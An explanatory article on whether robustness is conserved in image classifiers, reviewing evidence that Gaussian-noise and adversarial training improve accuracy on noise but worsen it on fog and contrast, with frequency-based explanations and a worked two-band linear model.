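# Is fragility conserved in image models? Trade-offs between high-frequency and low-frequency robustness

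## What would it mean for a model's fragility to be conserved?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until it correctly labels a large collection of example pictures. The classifier makes more mistakes on new pictures that are grainy, blurred or hazy in ways the examples were not. An obvious remedy is to add random grain, or noise, to the examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that models trained this way made fewer errors than ordinary models on noisy pictures but more on foggy ones.

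Gaining robustness to noise seems to have reduced robustness to fog, which is odd because nobody removed foggy images from the training data. Control engineers know similar trade-offs. The Bode sensitivity integral, a theorem about feedback systems, fixes the total logarithm of a system's sensitivity to disturbances over all frequencies, so reducing sensitivity at some frequencies increases it at others. In lecture slides, the control theorist John Doyle listed Bode's limit alongside those of thermodynamics and communication theory, and called interesting systems "robust yet fragile" (Doyle (2006)). In later slides, he referred to universal "conservation laws", with "constraints" in brackets as a gloss (Doyle (2012)). A related theory, highly optimized tolerance, holds that systems optimized against expected disturbances become very sensitive to unexpected ones.

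The word "conserved" is loose enough that two people could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether fragility is conserved in image classifiers. We therefore need to define both the word and the quantity that might be conserved.

### Fragility and three ways of training

A perturbation is any change to an input image, whether random, natural or chosen by an adversary. Ford and colleagues describe a classifier by its error set E, the set of all inputs that it labels wrongly. They assume that a perturbation leaves the correct label alone: a foggy truck is still a truck. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of the same images after the perturbation. Fragility is then the rise in error,

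$$P_{x\sim q}[x\in E]-P_{x\sim p}[x\in E].$$

A model that mislabels 5% of clean pictures and 30% of foggy ones would have a fragility to fog of 25 percentage points.

Corruptions are perturbations that imitate a natural or technical fault, such as fog, blur or noise. They test the average case because they aren't tailored to the model. An adversary tests the worst case by searching for a small change, within a size limit, that makes this particular model fail.

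The baseline in most experiments is a naturally trained model, whose training images have undergone only random flips and crops. Gaussian augmentation also adds an independent, normally distributed random number to every pixel. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) drew a new standard deviation for this noise at random at each training step, up to 0.1 for small images and 0.4 for larger ones, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. In adversarial training, an algorithm instead searches at each step for the changes to the training images, within the size limit, that most increase the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered images.

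### The corruption benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from two test sets introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This gives 75 conditions. The types fall under noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital faults (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

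Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of errors mostly reflects the hard ones. The usual summary, mean corruption error or mCE, divides by a baseline model's errors first:

$$\text{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\frac{T_c(f)}{T_c(b)}$$

Here N is the number of corruption types, and T_c is a model's error under corruption c, summed over the five severity levels. The model under test is f, and b is the baseline, which scores 100% by construction. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a 2012 network, as the baseline and said that any baseline would work. Yin and colleagues used their naturally trained model. Scores computed with different baselines are not comparable.

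Fragility is a rise in errors, but mCE counts all errors on corrupted pictures, so a model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on everything, including clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from the top and bottom of each fraction. ResNet-50, a later and far more accurate network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. This means it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but corruption increases its errors slightly more.

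File format can greatly affect measured robustness. The public version of ImageNet-C consists of compressed JPEG files. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, one noise-trained model from Ford and colleagues was 57% accurate when they applied the noise in memory but 10% accurate on the compressed files, though the pictures look almost the same to a person.

The benchmark is also ageing. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge training sets collected from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, and that scores on the older benchmarks are levelling off. A good score from a model trained on such data may only reflect prior exposure. A model with a small, known training set is therefore a cleaner test of how training on noise affects robustness to fog, even if it is no longer the best model.

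### Slow and fast waves in a picture

Fog changes a picture gradually from one side to the other, while grain changes it from pixel to pixel. The two-dimensional Fourier transform measures this difference by rewriting the image exactly as a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel ripples with its own direction, spacing and strength. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of its ripples that fit across the picture.

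In a picture that shades evenly from dark on the left to bright on the right, about three-quarters of the variation comes from waves that repeat once or twice across the width. By contrast, a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide is, apart from its average brightness, a single wave at the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent both horizontally and vertically. "Variation" here means energy, the square of a wave's strength, and a chart of energy against frequency is called a power spectrum.

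Ordinary photographs resemble the gradient more than the checkerboard, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. As Randono (2025) points out in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, a bright pixel near the top of a picture is probably sky, and so is a pixel a few steps away. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, trace the pattern to objects that are fairly uniform inside, have sharp edges and come in all apparent sizes. Large things such as tree trunks add energy at low frequencies, and fine detail such as leaves adds it at high ones. They describe a model by the physicist Daniel Ruderman in which an image is a pile of overlapping cardboard cut-outs, each painted a random grey. If the apparent sizes of the cut-outs follow a power law, this collage has the same kind of spectrum as a photograph.

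That spectrum falls roughly as 1/k², where k is the spatial frequency. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) credits the observation to David Field, and *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a slope close to −2 in patches from another collection of photographs. The exponent varies between image sets. According to Batterman and Woodward, Ruderman and William Bialek measured 1.81 in photographs of a New Jersey state park, while Randono found a value nearer 3 in a set of small greyscale pictures.

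Even the 1/k² rule concentrates energy in the low frequencies. In a 32-by-32 picture, waves of up to four cycles make up about 5% of all the waves but carry more than half of the energy under this rule, excluding average brightness.

Gaussian noise has no such slope. It spreads its energy evenly over all the waves, so Yin and colleagues call it high-frequency only in comparison with natural images. They classify a corruption by the change it makes, which is the corrupted picture minus the original. Fog and low contrast mostly alter the slow waves, while many kinds of blur mostly remove the fast ones.

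Papers label corruptions by frequency in different ways. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) agrees with Yin's group on fog and blur and treats elastic stretching as mixed, and *FastDINOv2* (2025) lists brightness, contrast, fog and frost as low-frequency. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) classes Gaussian blur as low-frequency, presumably because blur leaves the low frequencies in place. Labeling a corruption by the frequencies it changes makes more sense when the question is what disturbed the model. A reader who mixes the two conventions could find a trade-off between noise and blur where there is none, or miss one that exists.

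### The strong, middle and weak claims

Suppose training on noise makes a model better on noise and worse on fog. At least three claims about conservation fit that result.

The **strong claim** is that a model's total fragility is fixed regardless of the training method, so reducing it in one place increases it by the same amount elsewhere. This would be a conservation law in the physics sense and a true counterpart of Bode's integral.

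The claim that fragility is conserved has no content until someone specifies which total stays fixed, and two obvious candidates both change. On CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy over the corruptions from 77% to 81%, but also raised mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 108. The model improved on the first measure and got worse on the second because mCE divides the error on each corruption by the baseline model's error. Error on speckle noise fell from about 30% to 18%, lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.61, while error on brightness rose from about 5% to 13%, raising the ratio to 2.55. A defender of the strong claim can still propose another total, perhaps a sum of logarithms over frequencies, but has to do so before looking at the results.

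The defender also has to say which models the law covers. A program that picks one of CIFAR-10's ten labels at random is wrong 90% of the time with or without fog, so its fragility is zero everywhere. A useful classifier that sometimes fails because of fog has greater total fragility, so a conservation law could hold only among models that share some property, such as accuracy on clean pictures.

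Good evidence for the strong claim would be a derivation from assumptions that real classifiers meet, along with measurements showing that the total named in the claim stays the same under many kinds of training. Two models that the claim covers but that have clearly different totals would refute it.

The **middle claim** is that any model that becomes less fragile to one perturbation becomes more fragile to another, though the loss in robustness may be larger or smaller than the gain. The strong claim implies this, at least if total fragility is measured so that it rises whenever one of its parts does, but the middle claim can be true without the strong one.

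To test whether fragility is conserved, we need to fix the set of perturbations in advance, because anyone free to search all possible changes to a picture will nearly always find one on which the improved model does worse. The conclusion can depend on which set we choose. When Yin and colleagues trained a model with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, its accuracy improved on all but one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, which is close to a counterexample. But when they added single waves to the test pictures, one frequency at a time, the AutoAugment model was less robust than the baseline at some frequencies. The conclusion also depends on the baseline, because a carelessly trained model can improve on every perturbation at once, and this doesn't show whether a well-trained one can.

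A single model would refute the middle claim if it beat a well-trained baseline somewhere on the agreed set, by more than chance would explain, and lost nowhere. Supporting the claim is harder and calls for a proof, because even after a hundred failed attempts to avoid a loss, the next one could succeed.

The **weak claim** is that losses are common but avoidable. Supporting it requires repeated cases in which robustness to one kind of perturbation fell as robustness to another rose, and at least one clean case in which the second rose without the first falling. A broad survey showing that such losses are rare would refute it. So would a proof of the middle claim, since the two claims cannot both hold for the same models and perturbations.

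Hendrycks and Dietterich found a small example of this kind. Besides robustness to corruptions, they measured stability by how often a model's label flips between successive frames of a slowly changing picture. Batch normalization, a standard step that rescales signals inside a network, made one network more robust to corruptions but less stable. They declined to infer a fundamental trade-off, and their other results support that for these two measures. Moving from ResNet-50 to a related design, ResNeXt-50, improved both, cutting the relative mCE from 105.0% to 88.6% and the flip rate from 58.0% to 52.4%, each measured relative to AlexNet.

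## What happened to fog and contrast when models were trained on noise?

Ford and colleagues came across the loss of accuracy on fog while studying whether adversarial examples, the small tailored changes that make a classifier fail, are surprising given how often the same classifier fails on random noise. For a linear classifier, which separates classes with a flat boundary, the error rate on noise determines how far the nearest mistake is from the clean picture. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10-sized picture a distance of 5.54, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If the classifier gets 1% of those noisy pictures wrong, its nearest mistake must be only about 0.23 from the clean picture. Real networks came close to this relation, which suggested that training against noise and training against an adversary should have similar benefits.

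Ford and colleagues then ran the corruption benchmarks. Both methods raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, from 76.3% for the naturally trained model to 81.2% with Gaussian augmentation and 80.9% with adversarial training. But both did much worse than the natural model on fog and low contrast, and the researchers left the explanation to future work.

### Accuracy at each severity

For CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues used another group's published models, one trained naturally and one adversarially. They trained two more with Gaussian noise augmentation, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 for one and up to 0.4 for the other. The contrast corruption moves pixel values closer together, so the picture looks washed out, while fog adds a pale haze. The table shows the percentage of images each model labelled correctly at the mildest, middle and worst of the five severity levels.

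| Corruption and severity | Natural | Adversarial | Gaussian, up to 0.1 | Gaussian, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, mildest | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| Contrast, middle | 93.7 | 82.1 | 63.7 | 36.5 |
| Contrast, worst | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Fog, mildest | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Fog, middle | 94.0 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 52.0 |
| Fog, worst | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

At the worst contrast level, accuracy was 85.66% for the natural model, 55.29% after adversarial training and 19.36% after Gaussian augmentation at 0.1. Random guessing would give 10%. At the mildest level, the Gaussian model was only about four points behind the natural one, so a benchmark with only light fog and slightly reduced contrast would have missed most of the effect.

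Raising the limit on the training noise from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered average accuracy on fog further, from 71.5% to 51.8%. If robustness to noise and robustness to fog traded at a fixed rate, the model should have made fewer errors on noise in return. Instead, accuracy also fell on shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), from 91.8% to 84.6%, and on speckle noise, from 91.1% to 84.6%. It rose by three percentage points on impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Within the benchmark, then, most of the loss on fog came with no gain on noise. Fragility could still be conserved if the model trained on heavier noise does better under noise stronger than any in the benchmark.

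The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, where Ford and colleagues trained a different network, Inception v3, with noise of up to 0.4. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, while accuracy on fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0% and on contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. They did not test an adversarially trained network because nobody had yet published an ImageNet model with real adversarial robustness.

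### A second set of models

Yin and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the earlier paper, focused on this loss. They used Wide ResNet-28-10, a broad 28-layer network, on CIFAR-10, and the 50-layer ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The next table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Test pictures | Natural | Gaussian | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
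| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |

Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points and lowered it on fog by 18 and on contrast by 25. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by 15 points and lowered it on fog by 17. Both methods also greatly improved accuracy on glass blur, though neither included it in training.

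Some of the losses in the table reflect a general drop in accuracy rather than greater fragility, because the model lost at least as much accuracy on clean pictures. The adversarially trained model is eight points less accurate than the natural model on brightened pictures, but it is nine points less accurate on clean ones. Brightening lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the natural model, so adversarial training made the model less fragile to brightening.

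Whether adversarial training increased or reduced fragility to low contrast depends on the baseline. Yin's natural model lost 14 points between clean and low-contrast pictures and the adversarially trained model lost 10, so adversarial training seems to have reduced fragility. Ford's natural model, however, lost only about three points, from a clean accuracy of about 95% to an average of 92.2% on low contrast. Compared with that model, adversarial training increased fragility. The adversarially trained models in the two papers have the same average scores to two decimal places, 72.63% on fog and 77.00% on contrast, so they are almost certainly the same model. The disagreement comes entirely from the two natural models, which differ by ten points on contrast despite similar scores on fog and clean pictures.

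The evidence on fog is firmer. Fog lowered accuracy by 6 points for Yin's natural model, 15 for the adversarially trained model and 22 for the Gaussian model. The comparison is much the same with Ford's baseline. Gaussian augmentation also made the model more fragile to contrast changes, whichever baseline is used, since the augmented model lost 37 points in Yin's tests. Neither paper's accuracy tables show how much results vary across repeated training runs, but differences this large are unlikely to come from chance alone.

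On ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. Accuracy on clean images fell by only two percentage points, so most of the loss on fog and contrast was an increase in fragility. The effect appeared in three network designs and on two image datasets, although the two research teams had members in common.

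### One wave at a time

Fog differs from grain in more than spatial frequency; for example, it also makes the picture paler. To isolate the effect of frequency, Yin and colleagues added single waves of equal strength to images, measured each model's error, and plotted the results as a Fourier heat map.

To make one, the experimenter first picks a wave by choosing how many ripples fit across the picture and how many fit down it. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, give a plain formula for its value at each pixel:

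$$U(x,y)=A\cos\left(2\pi f\,\vec r\cdot\hat k-\varphi\right)$$

Here r is the pixel's position (x, y), the unit vector k̂ is the direction in which the ripples repeat, and f is the number of ripples per pixel in that direction. The phase φ shifts the ripples along k̂. The amplitude A makes every wave the same overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values, so that no wave has an advantage merely because it is stronger.

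The experimenter then adds the wave to every test picture or subtracts it, choosing at random for each colour channel. The model labels the altered pictures, and its error rate sets the colour of that wave's cells in a square chart. Repeating this for every wave fills the chart, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest towards the edges and corners. A 32-by-32 picture has just over 500 distinct waves. Nearly every wave fills two cells, on opposite sides of the centre, so the chart is symmetric.

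For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used waves of size 4, which change a typical pixel by about 12.5% of the range from black to white, and averaged the errors over 1,000 random test pictures. For ImageNet, they used waves of size 15.7, which change a typical pixel by only about 7% of the range because the pictures have more pixels. They tested on the whole ImageNet validation set and plotted the central 63-by-63 block of cells.

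The natural model's map has a small patch of low error at the centre and high error almost everywhere else. The maps for Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training show far lower error across the high frequencies, but a smaller central patch. Yin and colleagues call this loss at the lowest frequencies "subtle but distinct". The map for Gaussian augmentation changed in the same way on ImageNet.

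An ordinary model has plenty of room to improve. Soklaski and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet with a clean error of 5.7%. Waves of size 1 raised its average error to 24%, and the worst wave raised it to 83%. At size 4, which Yin's group used, the average error was 68% and the worst wave reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Noise training removes much of this fragility over a wide area of the map and adds some in a small area, so an unweighted sum over the map is unlikely to stay constant.

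### Noise confined to a band

Hardly any real image corruption consists of a single wave, so Yin and colleagues also tested random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. For each colour channel of each CIFAR-10 test picture, they drew Gaussian noise, filtered out everything outside a square block of frequencies, and rescaled the rest to a size of 8. They centred the block on either the lowest or the highest frequency, and varied its width.

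The rescaling gives low-frequency and high-frequency noise the same total energy. Without it, a wider band would also be a stronger perturbation, and the test couldn't separate the effect of frequency from that of strength.

When the noise was confined to a low-frequency block three cells wide, the natural model had less than half the error rate of either the model trained with Gaussian augmentation or the adversarially trained one. This block contains a uniform shift in brightness and waves with at most one ripple in each direction. Because the noise differs between colour channels, it looks more like a blotchy tint than grain. With high-frequency noise, the other two models did far better than the natural one.

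This is stronger evidence than the fog scores that the models differ in how they respond to frequency, because the perturbation has no haze, loss of contrast or other feature of a real fault. The natural model's advantage may also be narrow, as the three-by-three block covers only nine of the map's 1,024 cells. Those cells matter because natural images and fog both concentrate their energy near them. Yin and colleagues concluded that noise training biases a model towards low-frequency information, although training on noise with the same spectrum as fog made their model worse on fog.

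### What the compressed files hid

Ford and colleagues compared the compressed public ImageNet-C files with corruptions they applied in memory, and found that someone repeating the experiment with the public files could easily have found no loss of accuracy on fog. The table shows the accuracy of their Inception v3 models on fog, in percent.

| Fog severity | Natural, uncompressed | Gaussian, uncompressed | Natural, JPEG | Gaussian, JPEG |
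|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 58.1 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

Under the heaviest fog, Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% on uncompressed images, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the JPEG files. At the three mildest levels, it slightly raised accuracy on the JPEG files. Averaged over all five levels, it lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on uncompressed images and 0.1 points on the JPEG files. For contrast, the corresponding drops were 6.2 and 0.2 points.

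A likely reason is that the files test two corruptions at once. Compression leaves fine-grained artefacts, which Gaussian augmentation helps with. When the benchmark's own JPEG corruption was applied in memory, augmentation raised accuracy from 56.2% to 63.6%. Compressing the foggy pictures lowered the natural model's accuracy by 7.5 points on average, and the augmented model's by only 1.7. The augmented model's advantage on compression almost exactly cancelled its disadvantage on fog.

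Compression also hid most of the benefit of noise training. On Gaussian noise, augmentation gained 27 points when the images were corrupted in memory, but less than 4 on the compressed files. A researcher with only the public files would have seen a small improvement on noise and almost no loss on fog, and might have concluded that there was no trade-off.

The CIFAR-10 results aren't compression artefacts, because CIFAR-10-C stores its images as uncompressed arrays. The ImageNet losses that Yin's group found aren't either, because the group applied the corruptions in memory.

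### Later tests

Later papers often repeat the finding without retesting it. Soklaski and colleagues, for example, write that a targeted gain on Gaussian noise brings a marked loss on fog, but they cite the two 2019 papers for this. Recent experiments close to the original have had more mixed results, and most of them changed how noise was introduced during training.

The pattern did not hold in *FastDINOv2*. The paper used DINOv2, a method that learns image features without labels, and trained a simple classifier on those features. One comparison was between two models trained for the same number of passes through a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one with Gaussian noise applied to a random square patch of each training picture and one without. The model trained with noise was more accurate on Gaussian noise (48.7% versus 21.7%), fog (40.2% versus 38.4%) and contrast (47.8% versus 45.8%).

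The noise-trained model in this comparison improved on 14 of 19 corruptions. It got worse on snow, pixelation and three kinds of blur, but by no more than two points on each. This counts against the view that a large gain on noise requires a large loss on fog. But it isn't a direct replication, because the patches left part of each training picture clean, so the model could still learn from fine detail. The test set also derives from ImageNet-C. If the evaluation used the compressed files, compression could have hidden some loss on fog, though it clearly didn't hide the gain on noise.

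Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, kept noisy and clean pictures separate, inserting one pass through noisy training pictures after every five passes through clean ones. With Gaussian noise, a Wide ResNet's average error on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, fell from 52.6% to 47.5%. Excluding noise corruptions, average error on the other corruptions fell from 47.1% to 43.2%. Error on clean pictures fell by 0.8 points.

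Fine-tuning a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet produced similar improvements. Its average error on the corruptions other than noise fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. A ResNet-50 improved by less than one percentage point.

An average of this kind doesn't show how accuracy on fog changed. Yin's original Gaussian model averaged 81.4% on the 12 non-noise corruptions in the paper's table, slightly above the natural model's 80.6%, because gains on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression outweighed large losses on fog and contrast. The results of Wiemann and colleagues show that noise training can help with other corruptions on average and need not reduce clean accuracy, but they don't rule out a loss on fog.

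*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* reports that fine-tuning on either noise or blur improved accuracy on that corruption without helping or harming accuracy on the other. This fits Yin's 2019 results reasonably well, since Gaussian augmentation had mixed effects on blur there. It raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 79.1% but lowered it on motion blur from 80.8% to 77.2%.

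*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a training method that pushes a small network towards low-frequency features without training it on noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the network's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% on fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% on contrast. These losses are in the expected direction but far smaller than those from Gaussian augmentation, and clean accuracy also fell by 0.6 points.

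The effect was much larger in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, which covers tasks such as recognising fabrics and tissue samples. Networks trained on these images relied heavily on a few low-frequency components, and even the lightest fog cut their accuracy by up to 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. Fog had far less effect on a CIFAR-10 model, which used frequencies more evenly.

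## Why does training on noise move the weakness to low frequencies?

Random pixel noise hides fine detail first, because its energy is spread evenly across spatial frequencies while an image's energy is concentrated at low ones. The coarse structure remains visible, so a model trained on noisy images learns to rely on it. Fog changes the coarse structure and therefore reduces performance more in this model than in one that also uses fine detail.

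Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, express this as a signal-to-noise ratio at each spatial frequency k, the energy of the picture divided by the energy of the perturbation:

$$\text{SNR}(k)=\frac{E_{\text{picture}}(k)}{E_{\text{perturbation}}(k)}$$

For Gaussian noise, the denominator is constant across frequencies, so the ratio falls as fast as the image's spectrum. When Luo and colleagues scaled each perturbation to 10% of the image's energy, they found a similar decline for several corruptions and adversarial attacks.

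Suppose a 32-by-32 picture follows the 1/k² rule exactly and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a wave that repeats once across the picture has about 200 times the energy of the noise at that frequency. At five repeats it has about eight times the energy, and at 14 the two are equal. Doubling the noise's standard deviation to 0.2 lowers this crossing point to seven repeats. The heavier augmentation that Ford and colleagues tried used standard deviations up to 0.4, where the crossing point is between three and four repeats. This may be why training on the heavier noise reduced their model's accuracy on fog so much more.

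### Why an ordinary model uses fine detail

Fine detail is faint, but it helps a lot in predicting the label. Yin and colleagues showed this by training and testing models on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. A low-pass filter keeps only the slow waves. Even when this filter was so strong that the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, a model exceeded 30% accuracy, while guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. With a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fast waves, a model reached about 50% using detail so hard for people to see that the researchers had to stretch the contrast to show it in print.

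Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, coarse or fine, even one that a slight perturbation would wipe out.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how much CIFAR-10 models depend on fine detail. They used the discrete cosine transform to keep only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each picture. Three naturally trained networks scored 89% to 93% on ordinary pictures but only 27% to 61% on the filtered ones. Networks trained on filtered pictures scored 85% to 90% on ordinary pictures. So the naturally trained networks depended heavily on fine detail, even though they could have done nearly as well without it.

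The same researchers also tested whether a model's weak frequencies come from its training data or its design. They measured the smallest change within each frequency band that flips the model's label. On ImageNet, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this change was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks of the same design on the swapped pictures. The weak and strong bands largely swapped too. On CIFAR-10, where networks trained on the original pictures were about equally easy to fool at all frequencies, the swap made little difference, as one would expect.

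This is good causal evidence that a model is easiest to fool at the frequencies it uses to tell classes apart. Gaussian augmentation shifts those frequencies toward the low end because the noise hides high-frequency information and leaves most low-frequency information intact.

### Filtering the input

If reliance on coarse structure causes the loss of accuracy on fog, forcing a model to rely on it should produce the same loss without any noise in training. Yin and colleagues tested this by training a network with a fixed filter in front of it. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with each corruption averaged over the five severity levels.

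| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |

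On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on foggy images from 90.0% to 81.9%, about twice the loss on clean images, and raised accuracy on shot noise by seven points. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 17 points on foggy images and by only five on clean ones.

The high-pass filter had the opposite effect on ImageNet. Accuracy on fog rose from 57.2% to 64.6%, and accuracy on Gaussian noise fell from 44.9% to 39.8%. The reversal was incomplete on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell on every corruption, though by far less on fog than on noise. If we subtract the accuracy it lost on clean pictures, the high-pass model is slightly less fragile to fog than the natural model and slightly more fragile to low contrast.

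The low-pass filter removed far more than the high-pass filter. On ImageNet, it kept a 45 by 45 block of cells from a 224 by 224 grid, about 4% of the total. The high-pass filter kept a 223 by 223 block. By the paper's definition, it dropped only the average brightness and the waves that run exactly across or exactly down the picture. This small cut improved fog accuracy by seven points, which suggests that the damage from fog is highly concentrated.

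Part of each gain is expected, because the filter removes some of the corruption before the network receives the image. A low-pass filter removes most of the energy of pixel noise, and a high-pass filter removes the uniform part of a haze. The losses are more informative. A low-pass filter doesn't make fog thicker, so the extra errors on fog must come from the loss of fine detail, which the natural model could still use when fog had degraded the coarse structure.

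In a related test, Luo and colleagues replaced frequencies instead of deleting them. They trained networks on pictures from STL-10, another ten-class collection, after replacing either the low or the high frequencies of each picture with those of another picture chosen at random, so that only the unchanged frequencies predicted the label. The network that had to use low frequencies was more robust to Gaussian noise. The one that had to use high frequencies fitted its training pictures well but did poorly on new ones.

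Training on noise does more than filter out high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation improved accuracy on shot noise far more than the low-pass filter did, but it also reduced accuracy on fog more. The filter kept about a fifth of the frequency grid and left the noise there untouched. A model trained on noise has to classify images despite that remaining noise too, presumably by relying less on the middle frequencies and more on the very lowest.

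### A classifier with two bands

To see the mechanism exactly, suppose each picture consists of two numbers, one for its low-frequency content and one for its high-frequency content. The low and high numbers average 2 and 0.5 in one class of pictures, and −2 and −0.5 in the other. We call 2 and 0.5 the signals. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently and normally around their averages, with standard deviations of 2 for the low number and 0.2 for the high number.

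The low band has the larger signal, but it varies a lot, as background brightness does in real photographs. The high band has a faint signal that hardly varies. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. It is most accurate when each weight is the band's signal divided by its variance, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for the low band and 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 for the high band, so the classifier relies far more on fine detail than on the low band.

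The average picture of the first class scores 0.5 × 2 + 12.5 × 0.5 = 7.25. To flip its label by changing the low band alone, we have to lower the low-band value by 7.25/0.5 = 14.5. In the high band, a shift of 7.25/12.5 = 0.58 is enough.

Training noise with a variance of 1 in each band raises the variances to 5 and 1.04. The best weights are now 2/5 = 0.40 and 0.5/1.04 = 0.48. The noise barely changes the first weight and divides the second by 26.

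| | Natural training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, low band | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weight, high band | 12.5 | 0.48 |
| Shift that flips the average picture, low band | 14.5 | 2.60 |
| Shift that flips the average picture, high band | 0.58 | 2.16 |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 99.6% | 90% |
| Accuracy on noisy pictures | 71% | 85% |

The classifier has become harder to fool in the high band and much easier to fool in the low band, although its weight on the low band fell slightly. The low band became fragile because the high band no longer contributes a large score to outweigh a disturbance in the low band. Clean accuracy fell for the same reason: the classifier no longer relies heavily on the high band, which was its best evidence. As training noise increases, the shift needed to flip the classifier's decision approaches 2.125 in the low band and 8.5 in the high band, so the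 low band ends up weaker.

The two shifts in each column are linked. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the formula for the distance from any point to a linear classifier's boundary when only some directions are allowed. Write m for the signal in a band and w for its weight. For the average picture and a single band i, their formula gives the flipping shift

$$d_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{w_i}.$$

Dividing the signal in each band by its flipping shift, and adding up the results, gives

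$$\sum_i\frac{m_i}{d_i}=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_j w_j m_j}=1.$$

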